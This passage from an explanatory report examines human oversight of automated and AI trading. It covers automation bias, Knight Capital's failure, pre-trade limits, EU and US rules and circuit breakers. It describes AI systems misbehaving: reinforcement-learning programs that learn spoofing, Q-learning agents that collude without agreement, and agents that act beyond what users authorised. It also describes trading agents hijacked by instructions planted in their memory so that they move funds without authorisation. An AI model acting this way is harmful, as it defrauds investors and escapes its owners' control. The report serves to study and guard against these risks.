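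In the experiment closest to finance, people had the opposite problem and trusted the AI too little. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, recruited 1,411 banking and personnel professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023. Each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, for a loan or a job, and about two thirds of them had an AI's recommendation. Even when the AI clearly recommended one applicant, they followed it only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following it. The researchers call this algorithm aversion. The professionals were also no more likely to follow an AI that ignored gender and nationality than one that used both, although they knew which kind they had. Supervisors who trust an AI too little, like those who trust it too much, are not separating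 good output from bad.

None of these experiments tested traders supervising trading programs. The medical results carry over best to a trader who has to approve each order or respond to a warning, because the doctors also judged one case at a time and had to give an answer. They carry over less well to a trader who watches a program run and may go all day without having to decide anything. In the Pakistani trial, the doctors who received altered advice also faced planted errors in half their cases, while a trading program may run for months without a serious fault. A trader will therefore see far fewer errors, but will probably be less ready for each one. However, traders can see a loss within seconds, whereas a doctor may wait weeks to learn that a diagnosis was wrong. Automation bias is a reasonable thing to expect on trading desks, but neither the 7% nor the 14 points is a reliable estimate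 of its size there.

### Understanding and skill

An attentive supervisor also has to understand what they are looking at. Many teams build a large firm's trading systems over many years, and each team knows mainly its own part. The fault at Knight resulted from changes its programmers had made over nine years.

Knight struggled to describe its own systems even without time pressure. The 2010 rule on market access required Knight to keep a written description of its controls. The SEC found that the compliance department's first narrative left out the electronic trading group, a significant source of the firm's orders. The description did not cover one market-making desk until July 2012, about a year after the rule took effect, although that desk had made erroneous trades in the preceding months. Reviewers had to spend considerable time filling gaps and correcting errors in the document before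 they could assess any controls. A technician looking for a fault during live trading had little chance of reconstructing the whole system in a few minutes.

AI may leave each person with less of this knowledge. According to a law firm's article on Mondaq, financial firms typically divide knowledge of their AI systems, and access to the data, among their technology, operations, compliance and risk departments. The person with the authority to halt a system may then work in a different department from the person who can tell why it is going wrong.

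Skill can also fade through lack of use. Bainbridge argued that operators who rarely take over lose the abilities they will need when the automation fails, and that better automation gives them less practice. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) makes the same argument about people who supervise AI. It is a position paper that draws on other researchers' studies, and direct measurements of skill loss are scarce.

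The best-known measurement of lost skill comes from Poland, where 19 doctors used AI to help them find growths during colonoscopies. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in examinations without AI, they found a growth 28.4% of the time before they started using it and 22.4% afterwards. Something other than lost skill may explain some of this large drop, because the comparison was not randomised and involved different patients before and after.

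The evidence from finance is mostly opinion, with few measurements. In a 2025 survey of 312 financial services leaders, about 60% worried that over-reliance on AI might hold back their employees' critical thinking and judgement, according to Mondaq. The concern is plausible for trading. As programs take over routine orders, fewer people will have traded by hand through a market panic, which is when a supervisor may have to take over.

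Mitchell and colleagues recommend that firms rotate supervisors to protect their attention, train them to recognise fatigue and organise work so that they keep up their own skills. All of this takes staff time, which a rival may decide not to spend.

### Competition

Besides wages, human review costs a market maker money because faster traders can buy at its old price while someone approves the new one. A firm that requires approval may lose trades or win only those that nobody else wanted.

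Competition can lead firms to drop a safeguard they would all prefer to keep. Suppose two market makers each earn £10 million a year while both have a person approve unusual price changes. If only one drops the approval step, it takes business from its rival and earns £15 million, minus expected losses from faults the person would have caught. The rival's earnings fall to £2 million. If both drop the step, they split the business evenly and each earn £10 million, minus those expected losses.

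If the expected losses are £3 million, each firm does better by dropping the approval step, whatever its rival does. Both therefore drop it and end up with £7 million each instead of £10 million. A firm that brought the step back alone would fall to £2 million.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this reasoning to whole societies. It argues that economies and governments serve people's interests partly because they need people's work and cooperation. As AI takes over more of that work, this dependence weakens, and companies or countries that hold back risk losing ground to those that don't. On this view, people could lose most of their influence through many small decisions that each looked sensible, without any AI system seizing power.

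The history of electronic trading supports part of the argument. People have stopped making individual trading decisions where speed is profitable, and no firm can easily reverse that alone. But people still choose the strategies and own the firms, so this history offers much less support for the prediction that people will also lose control over what the systems are for.

A good reply is that firms have strong reasons of their own to avoid ruinous errors. In the example, if the expected losses are £9 million instead of £3 million, a firm that drops the approval step alone earns £6 million, compared with £10 million if it keeps the step. If its rival has already dropped the step, the firm earns £1 million by doing the same and £2 million by keeping it. So both firms keep the step. Real firms show such caution. Several of the largest banks and funds do not let AI decide trades by itself. According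 to the SEC, even Knight had an automatic shutdown for certain strategies in one of its trading groups if they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits.

But Knight had no such shutdown on the router that failed. A firm protects itself against the losses it expects, but it can underestimate them, and it has less reason to count losses that fall on others. Some investors who traded during Knight's 45-minute failure got worse prices because of its orders. The 2003 blackout cost the United States billions of dollars, and FirstEnergy paid no fine.

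A law also cannot rely on a firm's own supervisors to speak up for outsiders. Gaudeul and colleagues held follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of the professionals in their experiment, and found that participants saw their role as representing their employer's perspective and did not express willingness to challenge its guidelines. The reply to Kulveit and colleagues is therefore convincing for errors that would ruin the firm, but much weaker for errors that mainly harm other people.

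### What people can still do well

People are much better at supervision when they don't have to act in milliseconds. They can take a week to decide what a system is for and how much it may risk. The fund company in the flash crash could have set a minimum price for its sell program before the sale began. Citigroup's automatic controls, which people had set up in advance, blocked more than half of the mistaken order without anyone having to notice it.

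Human supervisors can also bring in information the system doesn't have. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found in an experiment with professional radiologists that background information about a case improved diagnoses, while an AI's predictions on average did not, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight. Similarly, a supervisor on a trading desk may know that a client never trades on this scale, or that the exchange changed its software overnight. Such knowledge is most useful for investigating a problem, which is better done after the faulty system has stopped trading.

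A person can also handle shutting a system down if the firm has decided beforehand what should trigger it. A written instruction to disconnect the router whenever unexplained positions passed a set amount would have removed most of Knight's delay. But a shutdown can itself do harm, as when many firms withdrew at once during the flash crash. Someone has to decide in advance who may order a shutdown despite that risk and on what evidence, because an operator who has to work this out during the emergency will probably wait too long.

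## What learning systems and AI agents change

A firm can write shutdown instructions in advance only if it has some idea how the system might fail. The programs in the three trading failures followed rules that people had written, and investigators could later use those rules to explain why each program had traded as it did. Some newer programs learn their own rules from experience, and others decide what to do by reading text. Both kinds are harder to check beforehand, and both may behave differently next month even if nobody changes the code.

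### What a supervisor can check

The pension fund that wants to sell 500,000 shares over an afternoon might use a fixed-rule program that sells 5% of the previous minute's trading volume and stops if the price falls below £9.80. A supervisor can read both rules and test them on past trading days before the program starts. The market can still behave unexpectedly, as it did in the flash crash, but the program will place the same orders for the same inputs until somebody changes its code or settings.

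With reinforcement learning, a program learns how fast to sell shares instead of following a rule that someone wrote. It tries different actions, receives a score for the result and gradually favours the actions that scored well. The score might be the average price it gets for the shares. A supervisor can check the scoring rule, the permitted actions, the training data and the test results, but the program stores what it has learned as a large set of numbers that mean little to a reader.

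The Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), a private body whose members trade in wholesale markets, expects practical limits on how far the inner workings of such models can be explained. Its *AI in Trading* (2026) recommends concentrating on outputs instead. For example, staff can measure how accurate a model's price forecasts were, even if they can't say what produced them.

A trading program that keeps learning while in use soon differs from the version that passed its tests. If the firm freezes the program after training, the test results remain a fair guide for as long as the market resembles the test conditions. The Dutch financial markets regulator, the AFM, says that behaviour can drift even when the code stays the same, because the data and the market change. The AFM's *AI in Capital Markets* (2026) also warns that later training can weaken safeguards built in earlier. It proposes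 that firms record every version, every retraining, every change to the program's objective and every human intervention.

The scoring rule itself can lead a program to manipulate the market. Suppose a program that is trying to sell happens to place some large buy orders and then cancels them. Other traders see the apparent demand, the price rises, and the program sells at a better price. Its score goes up, so it does the same again. It has learned spoofing, the practice to which Sarao pleaded guilty, although nobody at the firm intended it.

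An AI agent built on a language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text, might receive the pension fund's order as a written instruction to sell by the close without moving the price much. It could then read the news, look up the order book and start an execution algorithm. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (Aldridge, An and colleagues, 2026) describes one design that also keeps a layered memory, with daily news in the shallowest layer and quarterly reports further down. Two initially identical copies of such an agent could act differently a month later because they had read different things.

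Attackers can target an agent's memory. The AFM cites research on cryptocurrency trading agents in which attackers planted instructions in the records an agent stored as memory. The agent could then transfer funds without authorisation while apparently still pursuing its original goal, and the instructions stayed in its memory afterwards.

FINRA, the industry body that regulates American brokers, set out its concerns about AI agents in its 2026 oversight report. Its *GenAI* warns that agents may act beyond what the user authorised or intended, and that their many reasoning steps can make a result hard to trace or audit. It suggests that firms consider where to put a human in the loop and how to track and restrict an agent's actions. These are suggestions, but FINRA's existing rules apply whatever technology a broker uses.

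| Type of program | What a supervisor can check before it runs | What can change afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | The rules, the settings and their results on past data | The market; the rules, but only if somebody rewrites them |
| Learns from reward | The scoring rule, permitted actions, training data and test results | The strategy, if learning continues; how well it suits the market, even if learning has stopped |
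| Agent built on a language model | The instructions, tools, permissions, model version and test runs | What the agent reads and remembers; the model, if the supplier updates it |

### How trading programs can learn to collude

A supervisor could check one program thoroughly and still miss what happens when it interacts with other programs. Collusion usually means that competitors agree to compete less. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) tested whether trading programs could come to compete less without any agreement.

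An example with invented numbers, in proportions that follow their model, shows how much the programs could gain by trading less. A share trades at £100, and two traders know it is worth £112. Every 1,000 shares they buy push the price up by £1. If they compete, each buys 4,000 shares, the price rises to £108 and each makes £16,000. If each bought only 3,000, the price would rise to £106 and each would make £18,000. But each would be tempted to cheat, because a trader who bought 4,500 while the other kept to 3,000 would make £20,250 and leave the other with £13,500.

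In the simulations, two programs took the place of these traders. Both used Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning. Each program kept a table of scores, with a row for every situation it could recognise and a column for each of 15 order sizes. A situation consisted of the last price, the last true value and the current true value, which gave 3,100 situations and 46,500 scores. After each trade, the program updated one score:

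new score = 0.99 × old score + 0.01 × (profit just made + 0.95 × best score in the next situation)

At first the programs mostly chose order sizes at random, then they increasingly chose the size with the highest score. They could not communicate and did not know who else was trading. The rest of the market consisted of a trader placing random orders, investors who bought more when the price fell regardless of news, and a market maker who set prices using past data. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and ended each one only when neither program had changed its strategy for a million periods.

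When there was little random trading, the programs' profits ended up about three quarters of the way from the fully competitive level to the perfect cartel level. That was only about 10% more than they would have earned by competing, because even a perfect cartel of two earns only about 12.5% more in this model. In the example, each would make roughly £17,500.

The programs limited their trading because trading more heavily no longer raised their profits overall. With little random trading, the last price was a good indication of how heavily both had traded. The programs learned to trade moderately after a moderate price move and heavily after a large one. When the researchers forced one program to trade heavily for a single period, it gained and the other lost. In the next period both traded heavily, and both earned less than usual. In the most convincing test, the researchers removed the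 last price from the programs' inputs. The extra profit disappeared, so it must have depended on this reaction to prices.

When there was a lot of random trading, the last price revealed very little, but the programs still made extra profits. Dou and colleagues call the cause "artificial stupidity". A large order loses a lot of money when random trades push the price the wrong way. The program then gives that order size a low score and rarely tries it again, so the score stays low even though the loss was bad luck. A lucky gain can make a score too high, but the program then repeats the order until the score comes back down. The programs gradually stop placing large orders. Each could earn more by trading more heavily, but both benefit because they make the same mistake.

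This makes a simple technical rule risky. Dou and colleagues warn that limiting a program's memory might prevent the reaction to past prices but make the learning error worse. Competition law may not help much either, because investigators look for communication or shared intent, and this case involves neither.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that it makes no sense to speak of collusion without agreement or intent. That is a fair objection to the word and a good reason to be careful about accusing anyone of wrongdoing, but it doesn't reduce the harm to the investors on the other side. In the simulations, with more collusion, prices were less accurate and each order moved the price further. When there was little random trading, the programs' profits came almost entirely from the investors who ignored news.

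Real markets differ greatly from this model, in which the two programs know exactly what the asset is worth, every asset lasts for one period, and the conditions never change. Sessions took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. At one period per second, that is about 230 days to almost 1,600 years of continuous trading. Real programs trade faster than that, and firms can shorten the process further by training them in simulated markets. But each firm has to guess how its rivals' programs behave when it builds a simulation, so the strategies learned there may not be compatible when the real programs trade with each other. Collusion also generally weakened as the number of traders increased from two to nine.

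Dou and colleagues call the work a proof of concept, which seems right. It shows that algorithms can collude without instructions, but it can't show how often they do. In slides for a European Central Bank conference, Goldstein (2026) says that limited data make the question hard to study in real markets, and that people may still have an advantage over the algorithms in many cases.

A follow-up study, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, gave the programs the ability to plan ahead. They learned to coordinate over many periods, again without communicating. According to Goldstein's summary, they bought together to create a bubble and then sold together, which caused a crash-like fall. That would be more serious than a 10% gain in profits, but it too has only happened in simulations.

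### When many firms use the same model

Programs can move together without learning from one another if they contain the same model or read the same data. Suppose ten firms own the same share, and each has a model that wrongly signals "sell" on one day in 20. If the errors are independent, at least five firms will sell by mistake together on about one trading day in 16,000, or roughly once in 60 years. If all ten use the same model, they will all sell by mistake on one day in 20. In both cases, each firm's own tests would show the same 5% error rate.

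The sales can then push the price down, and when the models take in the lower price, some may signal "sell" again. Market makers with similar models may charge more for trading or withdraw from the market, which leaves fewer buyers. The AFM thinks this is most likely under stress, when markets no longer resemble the data that firms used to train and test their models.

Real firms fall between the two extremes. They may buy a model from the same supplier but add their own data, limits and goals. Still, British firms buy many of their most important AI systems, so common suppliers are a realistic concern.

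Shared data can have the same effect even if every model is different. The AFM gives an example from April 2025, when an account on X with just over 1,100 followers falsely claimed that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause on tariffs. Within minutes the S&P 500 went from a 4.7% loss to a 3.4% gain, and it fell back before the White House denied the story. The AFM presents this as a feedback loop among trading algorithms. The episode shows how quickly one false report can move a whole market, but not how much of the movement came from AI and how much from people or older programs reacting to the same news.

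Requiring firms to use different models would reduce this risk but not rule out collusion. In the Wharton interview *AI-Powered Collusion in Financial Markets*, Goldstein says that similar algorithms make collusion easier but are not necessary for it. Programs that start out different can also become more alike by learning from the same market.

### What firms use today

Learning models are already common in trading, but they mostly handle small tasks within larger systems. The AFM found in 2023 that machine learning was widespread in algorithmic trading. According to the FMSB, the most common use in 2026 was to give a conventional program inputs, such as price or volume forecasts, which it then used to place orders. Some uses affect trading more directly. For example, Dou and colleagues note that the SEC has approved a Nasdaq order type based on reinforcement learning.

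Regulation Tomorrow's *Use of AI by asset managers* (2026) reports that 53% of the 323 Dutch institutions in an AFM survey used AI or planned to within a year. Adoption was higher among larger fund managers and firms that trade with their own money. The survey covered all kinds of AI, so the figure doesn't show how many institutions let AI trade.

Agents that trade autonomously are much rarer. In February 2026 the FMSB knew of no generative AI (the kind that includes language models) being used to trade directly. The AFM reported in April that fully autonomous trading by agents was not widespread. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert, a senior FINRA executive, lists agents that execute trades among the types that brokers are beginning to explore. The autumn reports on large American banks and funds and on British firms also suggest that such agents are rare.

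Surveys of firms can miss agents that customers run for themselves. The AFM points out that such agents still need an intermediary, such as a broker, to reach the market. A broker that lets customers' agents trade can check each order against the money in the account, but it can't easily tell whether the customer wanted the trade. Suppose a customer asks an agent to move some savings into something safer, and the agent buys a risky bond fund because it was described as safe on a web page. The broker would see nothing unusual in the order.

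Qualified oversight is hard in this arrangement because nobody has all five parts. The customer has the authority to stop the agent, but may not understand it or be watching. The broker's staff may understand trading well, but they don't have the customer's instruction or the agent's reasoning. The AFM proposes that every agent able to place, change or cancel orders should have a "sponsor-of-record", a person or company responsible for it. Any further agents that an agent creates would inherit its regulatory status. The AFM also worries that people may set up unauthorised routes around brokers as agents become more independent.

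### Whether existing controls are enough

The FMSB makes the strongest case against alarm. It argues that the danger depends more on a model's task and how much freedom it has than on whether it is called AI. Today's models operate within trading systems that limit price, order size and total position independently of the AI, and human traders can intervene. The FMSB therefore concludes that AI's potential to cause market-wide harm "appears limited" at present, and sees no clear need for separate AI rules.

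Its members would have to comply with any such rules, so some caution is warranted. But the AFM, which has no such interest, describes current use in much the same way. The argument is also convincing for a mistake inside one firm, because a working limit on Knight's positions would have stopped its router whether the orders came from old code or a learning program.

It is less convincing for harm that arises between firms. In the example of the two traders, collusion means buying 3,000 shares instead of 4,000, and limits on order size block only orders that are too large. Ten firms that sell at the same moment may each stay within their own limits. Human supervision has the same gap, because a trader who watches one program sees good profits and modest orders.

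The FMSB discusses a hypothetical case in which two bond dealers separately use reinforcement-learning agents to set prices with little human input. Both agents might withdraw from the market at once, or one might react to the effect of its own trades as if it were news and trade even faster. The FMSB argues that people and conventional programs can cause the same problems, and that model checks and independent controls should detect prohibited behaviour. But it accepts that so much autonomy would make it harder to test a system and judge whether its controls are reasonable. Current US guidance for banks on checking models doesn't cover agents.

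Variety among competitors and their models probably protects better than order limits against harm that arises between firms. More competitors make collusion harder, and different models are less likely to make the same mistake on the same day. Gong (2026) argues in *AI Agents in Financial Markets* that the risk to markets depends less on how capable the agents are than on how varied they are, how tightly firms connect them to trading and how well firms govern them. Gong expects most agents to remain supervised, with limited powers, in the near term. That fits what firms report so far, although the paper is mainly theoretical and Gong doesn't test its full model against market data. The prediction depends on firms continuing to pay for supervision even when rivals might save money by dropping it.

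Goldstein (2026) argues in *AI Trading in Financial Markets* that studying each algorithm in isolation is not enough, because each one learns from a market made up of other algorithms. The AFM similarly wants tests of whether models react alike under stress. A firm can test its own models by simulating a crash, but it doesn't know how its rivals' models would react. An exchange or regulator that can see every firm's orders is better placed to notice when several firms repeatedly make the same trade at the same time.

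## Limits and stop controls that act without a person

People can decide in advance how much a program may buy, at what prices and how quickly, even when it trades too fast for anyone to approve its orders. A machine then has to enforce those limits, but none enforced Knight's $2 million limit.

### An order's path through the controls

Suppose a trading program sends an order to buy 1,000 shares at $50 each, the current price. The order has to pass several pre-trade controls before it leaves the firm.

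A price collar blocks orders priced too far from the market price. If a share trades at $50 and the collar is 5%, an order at $52 passes, but the collar blocks an order at $500, perhaps the result of a misplaced decimal point. A maximum order value of, say, $1 million blocks orders that are too large in money terms, but it would miss the $500 order if that order were for 100 shares, worth only $50,000. A separate cap on the number of shares catches mistakes in very cheap shares, since a million shares at ten cents cost only $100,000.

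The position limit blocks an order if its value, plus what the program has already bought and its other open orders, would exceed, for example, $10 million. The message limit caps how many new orders, changes and cancellations the program can send in a second.

Once the order has reached the exchange, the firm can only react. A real-time alert warns staff that a program is behaving unusually, for instance by trading ten times as much as normal. A kill function cancels the firm's open orders and stops it from sending new ones, but it doesn't reverse completed trades, so the firm still owns whatever the program bought. The last control is the exchange's circuit breaker, which pauses trading in the share for everyone, no matter who moved the price.

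### What the limits do to a faulty program

Now a fault makes the program send 200 of these orders every second. Each has a normal price and size, so the price collar and the maximum order value let them all through. At $50,000 an order, the program would buy $10 million of shares a second. A limit of 100 messages a second cuts this to $5 million, and the $10 million position limit stops the program after two seconds. If the price falls 5% before the firm can sell the shares, it loses $500,000.

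The table compares this result with what happens when a limit is missing. It assumes that every order trades at once and that, without a position limit, an alert takes five seconds and a person takes another 40 to use the kill function.

| Limits in place | Shares bought before the program stops | Loss if the price falls 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Message limit and position limit | $10 million in 2 seconds | $500,000 |
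| Position limit only | $10 million in 1 second | $500,000 |
| Message limit only | $225 million in 45 seconds | $11.25 million |
| Neither | $450 million in 45 seconds | $22.5 million |

The position limit reduces the loss more than the message limit does. The message limit makes no difference while the position limit holds, but it halves the loss if the position limit fails. The two larger loss figures are probably too low, because a firm that bought hundreds of millions of dollars of one share in 45 seconds would push the price up, then push it down again when it sold.

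A position limit also has to count orders when the program sends them. If it counted only completed trades, and reports of those arrived a second late, the program could send another $5 million of orders in the meantime. For this reason, the SEC's *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2010) requires American brokers to count orders on entry. But most of a market maker's orders never trade, and counting them all in full would block normal business. The SEC therefore lets brokers discount open orders by their likelihood of trading, provided they keep checking that the discount is accurate.

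The discount is least reliable in a crash. A market maker that counts each open order at a tenth of its value can have $100 million of buy orders open under a $10 million limit. If prices collapse, all those orders might trade at once.

### The legal duties in the European Union

The EU's main law on investment markets, MiFID II, states the general duty in Article 17, part of its title *Authorisation and operating conditions for investment firms*. A firm that uses algorithmic trading must have effective systems and risk controls that suit its business. These have to:

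- make its trading systems resilient, with enough capacity for the work they do;
- hold those systems to "appropriate trading thresholds and limits";
- stop mistaken orders, and any other malfunction that could make the market disorderly or add to existing disorder.

The firm must also test and monitor the systems and have arrangements to deal with a failure. Under the current EU text, as reproduced by Better Regulation, the systems' resilience and capacity must also meet the EU's 2022 regulation on digital resilience.

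The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which calls for different controls before, during and after trading because the risks differ. Its chapter *Resilience of trading systems* contains these duties:

| Article | What the firm must do |
|---|---|
| 12 | Be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all trading venues, and identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client responsible for each order |
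| 15(1) | Apply price collars, maximum order values, maximum order volumes and maximum message limits to all financial instruments |
| 15(3) | Disable a trading system automatically after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated staff member switches it back on |
| 15(4) and (5) | Set market and credit risk limits, and automatically block or cancel orders that risk compromising the firm's own risk thresholds |
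| 16 | Monitor all algorithmic trading in real time, through both the trader in charge and an independent risk function, with alerts within five seconds of the relevant event |
| 17(4) | For derivatives, control the maximum long and short positions (bets on a rise and on a fall) as part of its checks after trading |

Article 12 covers cancelling orders but not stopping an algorithm from sending new ones. For that, a firm relies on Article 14, which requires it to be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading.

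The regulation requires the alert within five seconds but sets no such deadline for the human response. Staff must respond "in a timely manner", and the firm must have a process for acting as soon as possible. In the example, the faulty program with a message limit but no position limit could buy $25 million of shares before the alert was due. Human monitoring under Article 16 is therefore a second safeguard against fast faults, and it works properly only if the automatic limits have already contained the damage.

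A firm still has these duties when a person approves its orders. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's national market regulators, explains in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) that trading is still algorithmic if a program chooses an order's price, size or timing and a trader then authorises it. This reading is sensible because a trader who approves hundreds of orders a day will probably not examine each one.

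### The American rule and "direct and exclusive control"

The American duty comes from the SEC's 2010 *Market Access Rule 15c3-5*, under which the SEC penalised Knight. The rule requires brokers to have controls "reasonably designed" to reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital thresholds, which brokers must set for each customer and for themselves. The controls must also reject orders that look like duplicates, or whose price or size is out of line, whether judged one order at a time or over a short period.

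The rule is less specific than the EU's. It requires that surveillance staff receive immediate reports of completed trades, but doesn't specify a kill function or a deadline for alerts. It also doesn't apply to ordinary futures contracts, as SEC staff confirmed in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014). The large sell program in the flash crash traded futures, so this rule would not have covered it.

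To show why the checks must be automatic, the SEC described a faulty algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If staff take two minutes to notice, the algorithm will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

The controls must be "under the direct and exclusive control" of the broker. Before the rule, some brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's identity without any checks, a practice known as naked access. Others relied on assurances from customers that they had their own controls. The SEC objected that these customers were in effect policing themselves, while the broker was responsible for every trade.

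Now only the broker's own staff may raise or lower a customer's limit during the day. The broker can buy its control software from a supplier that is independent of the customer, but it can't give the supplier or a sister company the power to adjust the controls. It may, however, sign a written contract that lets another registered broker, closer to the final customer, run certain regulatory checks, such as surveillance for manipulation. The original broker can't hand over the financial limits in this way, and it remains responsible for everything.

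The EU has similar rules. Article 17 of MiFID II prohibits firms from giving clients direct electronic access to an exchange without such controls, and ESMA expects the firm providing access to have sole authority over the limits. These rules already help with AI agents that customers run for themselves, because even if an agent misreads what its owner wants, the broker cannot lawfully let it raise its own limit.

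### Who may change a limit

Neither the EU nor the United States prescribes specific limits. Each firm sets its own to suit its business, and can set them too high to stop anything. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* lists failings that include unreasonable thresholds, price checks that left out whole types of order, and temporary increases in limits that firms had no adequate procedures for approving or reversing. Some firms also failed to add up a customer's messages across exchanges. In the example, a limit of 100 messages a second that applied separately at two exchanges could let through all 200 faulty orders.

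ESMA and the national regulators examined pre-trade controls in 2024 to follow up on the 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets. They found that most firms had such controls but set them up and governed them in different ways that were "not always robust". ESMA responded with its briefing of February 2026, which is not binding, although regulators can use it when they inspect firms.

ESMA distinguishes hard blocks from soft ones and holds that firms must have hard blocks to comply with Article 15. A block does not count as hard if the trader or the trading desk can override it, and traders must not be able to get round a hard block by splitting the order into smaller ones. A trader may override a hard block with someone else's consent only if the firm has first thoroughly reviewed the block's settings. Any change to those settings should involve the risk management and compliance departments.

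Article 15(6) of the regulation allows a firm to submit a blocked order in exceptional circumstances, for a specific trade and on a temporary basis. The risk management function must verify the order and a designated person must authorise it.

Soft blocks are optional, but ESMA strongly recommends them. They should warn the trader at a lower threshold than the hard block, and the trader should have to take an active step to override them, such as entering the order again. Such a step would have made it harder for Citigroup's trader to dismiss the warnings unread. ESMA also wants repeated soft blocks to alert the staff who monitor trading. FINRA considers it good practice for staff to write down why they released an order, and for a supervisor to review those reasons separately.

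When an algorithm splits a large order into smaller ones, ESMA expects limits on both the original order and the smaller ones, with a running total so that the smaller orders never add up to more than the original. Knight's router lacked such a check. Even a crude cap of 100 trades per client order would have limited it to about 21,000 trades instead of more than 4 million.

ESMA also asks firms, when they set limits, to consider the full range of signals a model could send to the trading program, including those from AI whose output is hard to predict.

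ESMA does not consider the head of a trading desk independent of the desk's traders, or an IT department equipped with the powers or tools to challenge them. If people who profit from the trades can't control the limits, a trader with a good reason to exceed a limit in a volatile market may have to wait. For a hard block, that delay is worth accepting, because a mistaken exception would do the most damage in a volatile market.

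### Do circuit breakers calm markets?

A firm's own limits cannot stop a fall that many firms cause together. Trading in American shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, as Vereckey explains in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*. A 13% fall stops it for another 15 minutes, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. In 2010 the lowest threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index. The Dow fell 9.2% in that year's flash crash, so the circuit breaker never took effect, according to IEX's *Price discovery during market wide circuit breakers part 1* (2020).

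A pause gives people time to find out what is happening. But investors who fear being unable to sell for 15 minutes may sell before the pause begins. Their selling pushes the price closer to the threshold and gives others a reason to sell early too. Economists call this the magnet effect.

In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), Chen, Petukhov and colleagues compared a model market with and without a circuit breaker. With the breaker, prices became much more volatile as they approached the threshold for a halt, which made a halt more likely. They then examined trades in E-mini futures from 2013 to 2020. As the market neared a threshold, volatility and trading volume rose and large falls became more likely, as the model had predicted.

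China's experience fits this account. In January 2016 it introduced a circuit breaker with a 5% threshold. The breaker stopped trading on two of its first four days, and China soon abolished it. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) finds that the halts failed to stabilise the market and made prices adjust more slowly to news.

The American breaker halted trading four times in March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, and researchers disagree about its effects. *Circuit breakers and market quality*, a study on the website of the exchanges' trade association, reports that traders held back just before the halts and that selling pressure eased afterwards, which is the opposite of a magnet effect. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* finds more volatility and wider gaps between buying and selling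 prices just after trading resumed, but also more buying of the hardest-hit shares. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy notes that prices seemed to fall faster as they neared the threshold, but quotes the New York Stock Exchange's report that on three of the four days the market then stayed near a 7% loss for most of the day. On 16 March the market later fell almost twice as far.

Four halts in one month are too few to settle the question, and nobody can observe the same days without a circuit breaker. The futures data have a similar weakness, because a market that has already fallen 6% might be volatile even without one.

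Researchers have better evidence on pauses in single shares, which are far more common. Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues (2020), in *Market impacts of circuit breakers*, studied European halts for ESMA in a sample of 10,000 shares and other instruments from 2016. Volatility fell after a halt and prices still adjusted to news, but the gap between buying and selling prices widened sharply, according to The TRADE's *ESMA study finds circuit breakers significantly widen bid-ask spreads*.

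*The cross-sectional spillovers of single stock circuit breakers* (Brugler, Linton and colleagues, 2018) more carefully compared halts on the London Stock Exchange with near misses, in which a share's price had moved almost far enough to cause a halt. After a halt, other shares became less volatile and easier to trade. The earlier *Circuit Breakers on the London Stock Exchange* (Brugler and Linton, 2014) suggests that a halt may not improve trading in the halted share, but can keep trouble from spreading to other shares when the market is falling.

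The case for pausing trading in a single share is fairly good, but a pause for the whole market can backfire if its threshold is too close to ordinary price movements. According to Vereckey, Chen recommends wider thresholds in markets where prices normally move more, and thinks regulators should look for direct signs of disorder instead of relying on price alone.

Exchanges also need to coordinate. In the flash crash, shares kept falling after the pause in futures. European exchanges use quite different circuit breaker settings even for the same instrument, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA publishes supervisory briefing on the calibration of circuit breakers* (2023). ESMA has since proposed new EU standards for exchanges, including standards on circuit breakers, according to RegAlert's *Final Report on SI notification, volume cap and circuit breakers* (2025).

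### What these controls miss

Suppose a market maker's program always sells shares one cent too cheaply. It sells 2 million shares a day and buys them back within minutes. Its prices stay within the collar, its orders are small and its position never comes near $10 million, yet it loses $20,000 a day. After 60 trading days the loss is $1.2 million, more than twice what the faulty program lost in two seconds. A person who compares each day's results with what the program should have earned has weeks to find this error and a good chance of finding it.

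Limits also miss mistaken orders that are no larger than normal ones. If a desk sometimes needs to send orders of $50 million, its maximum order value has to be at least that high. If a trader means to spend $500,000 and types two extra zeros, the order will then get through. Separate limits for each share or client would catch more mistakes, but they would also block more valid orders, and staff who release valid orders all day may stop checking them closely.

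A price collar that compares each order only with the latest trade can miss a steady fall, because the collar moves down with the market and a program can keep selling. EU law therefore also requires collars that apply over a period of time. Such a collar might have stopped the large seller in the flash crash, depending on the period and percentage chosen. A limit on the total size of the sale would not have helped, because the company wanted to sell all 75,000 contracts.

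Harm that builds up across many firms is the hardest to prevent. If 30 firms each have a $10 million limit, together they can sell $300 million of shares without any firm breaching its limit. Stop controls can then worsen the harm, as they did in the flash crash when many firms' programs shut down at once. EU law requires each firm to be able to shut down without causing disorder, but no firm can know how many others will shut down at the same time.

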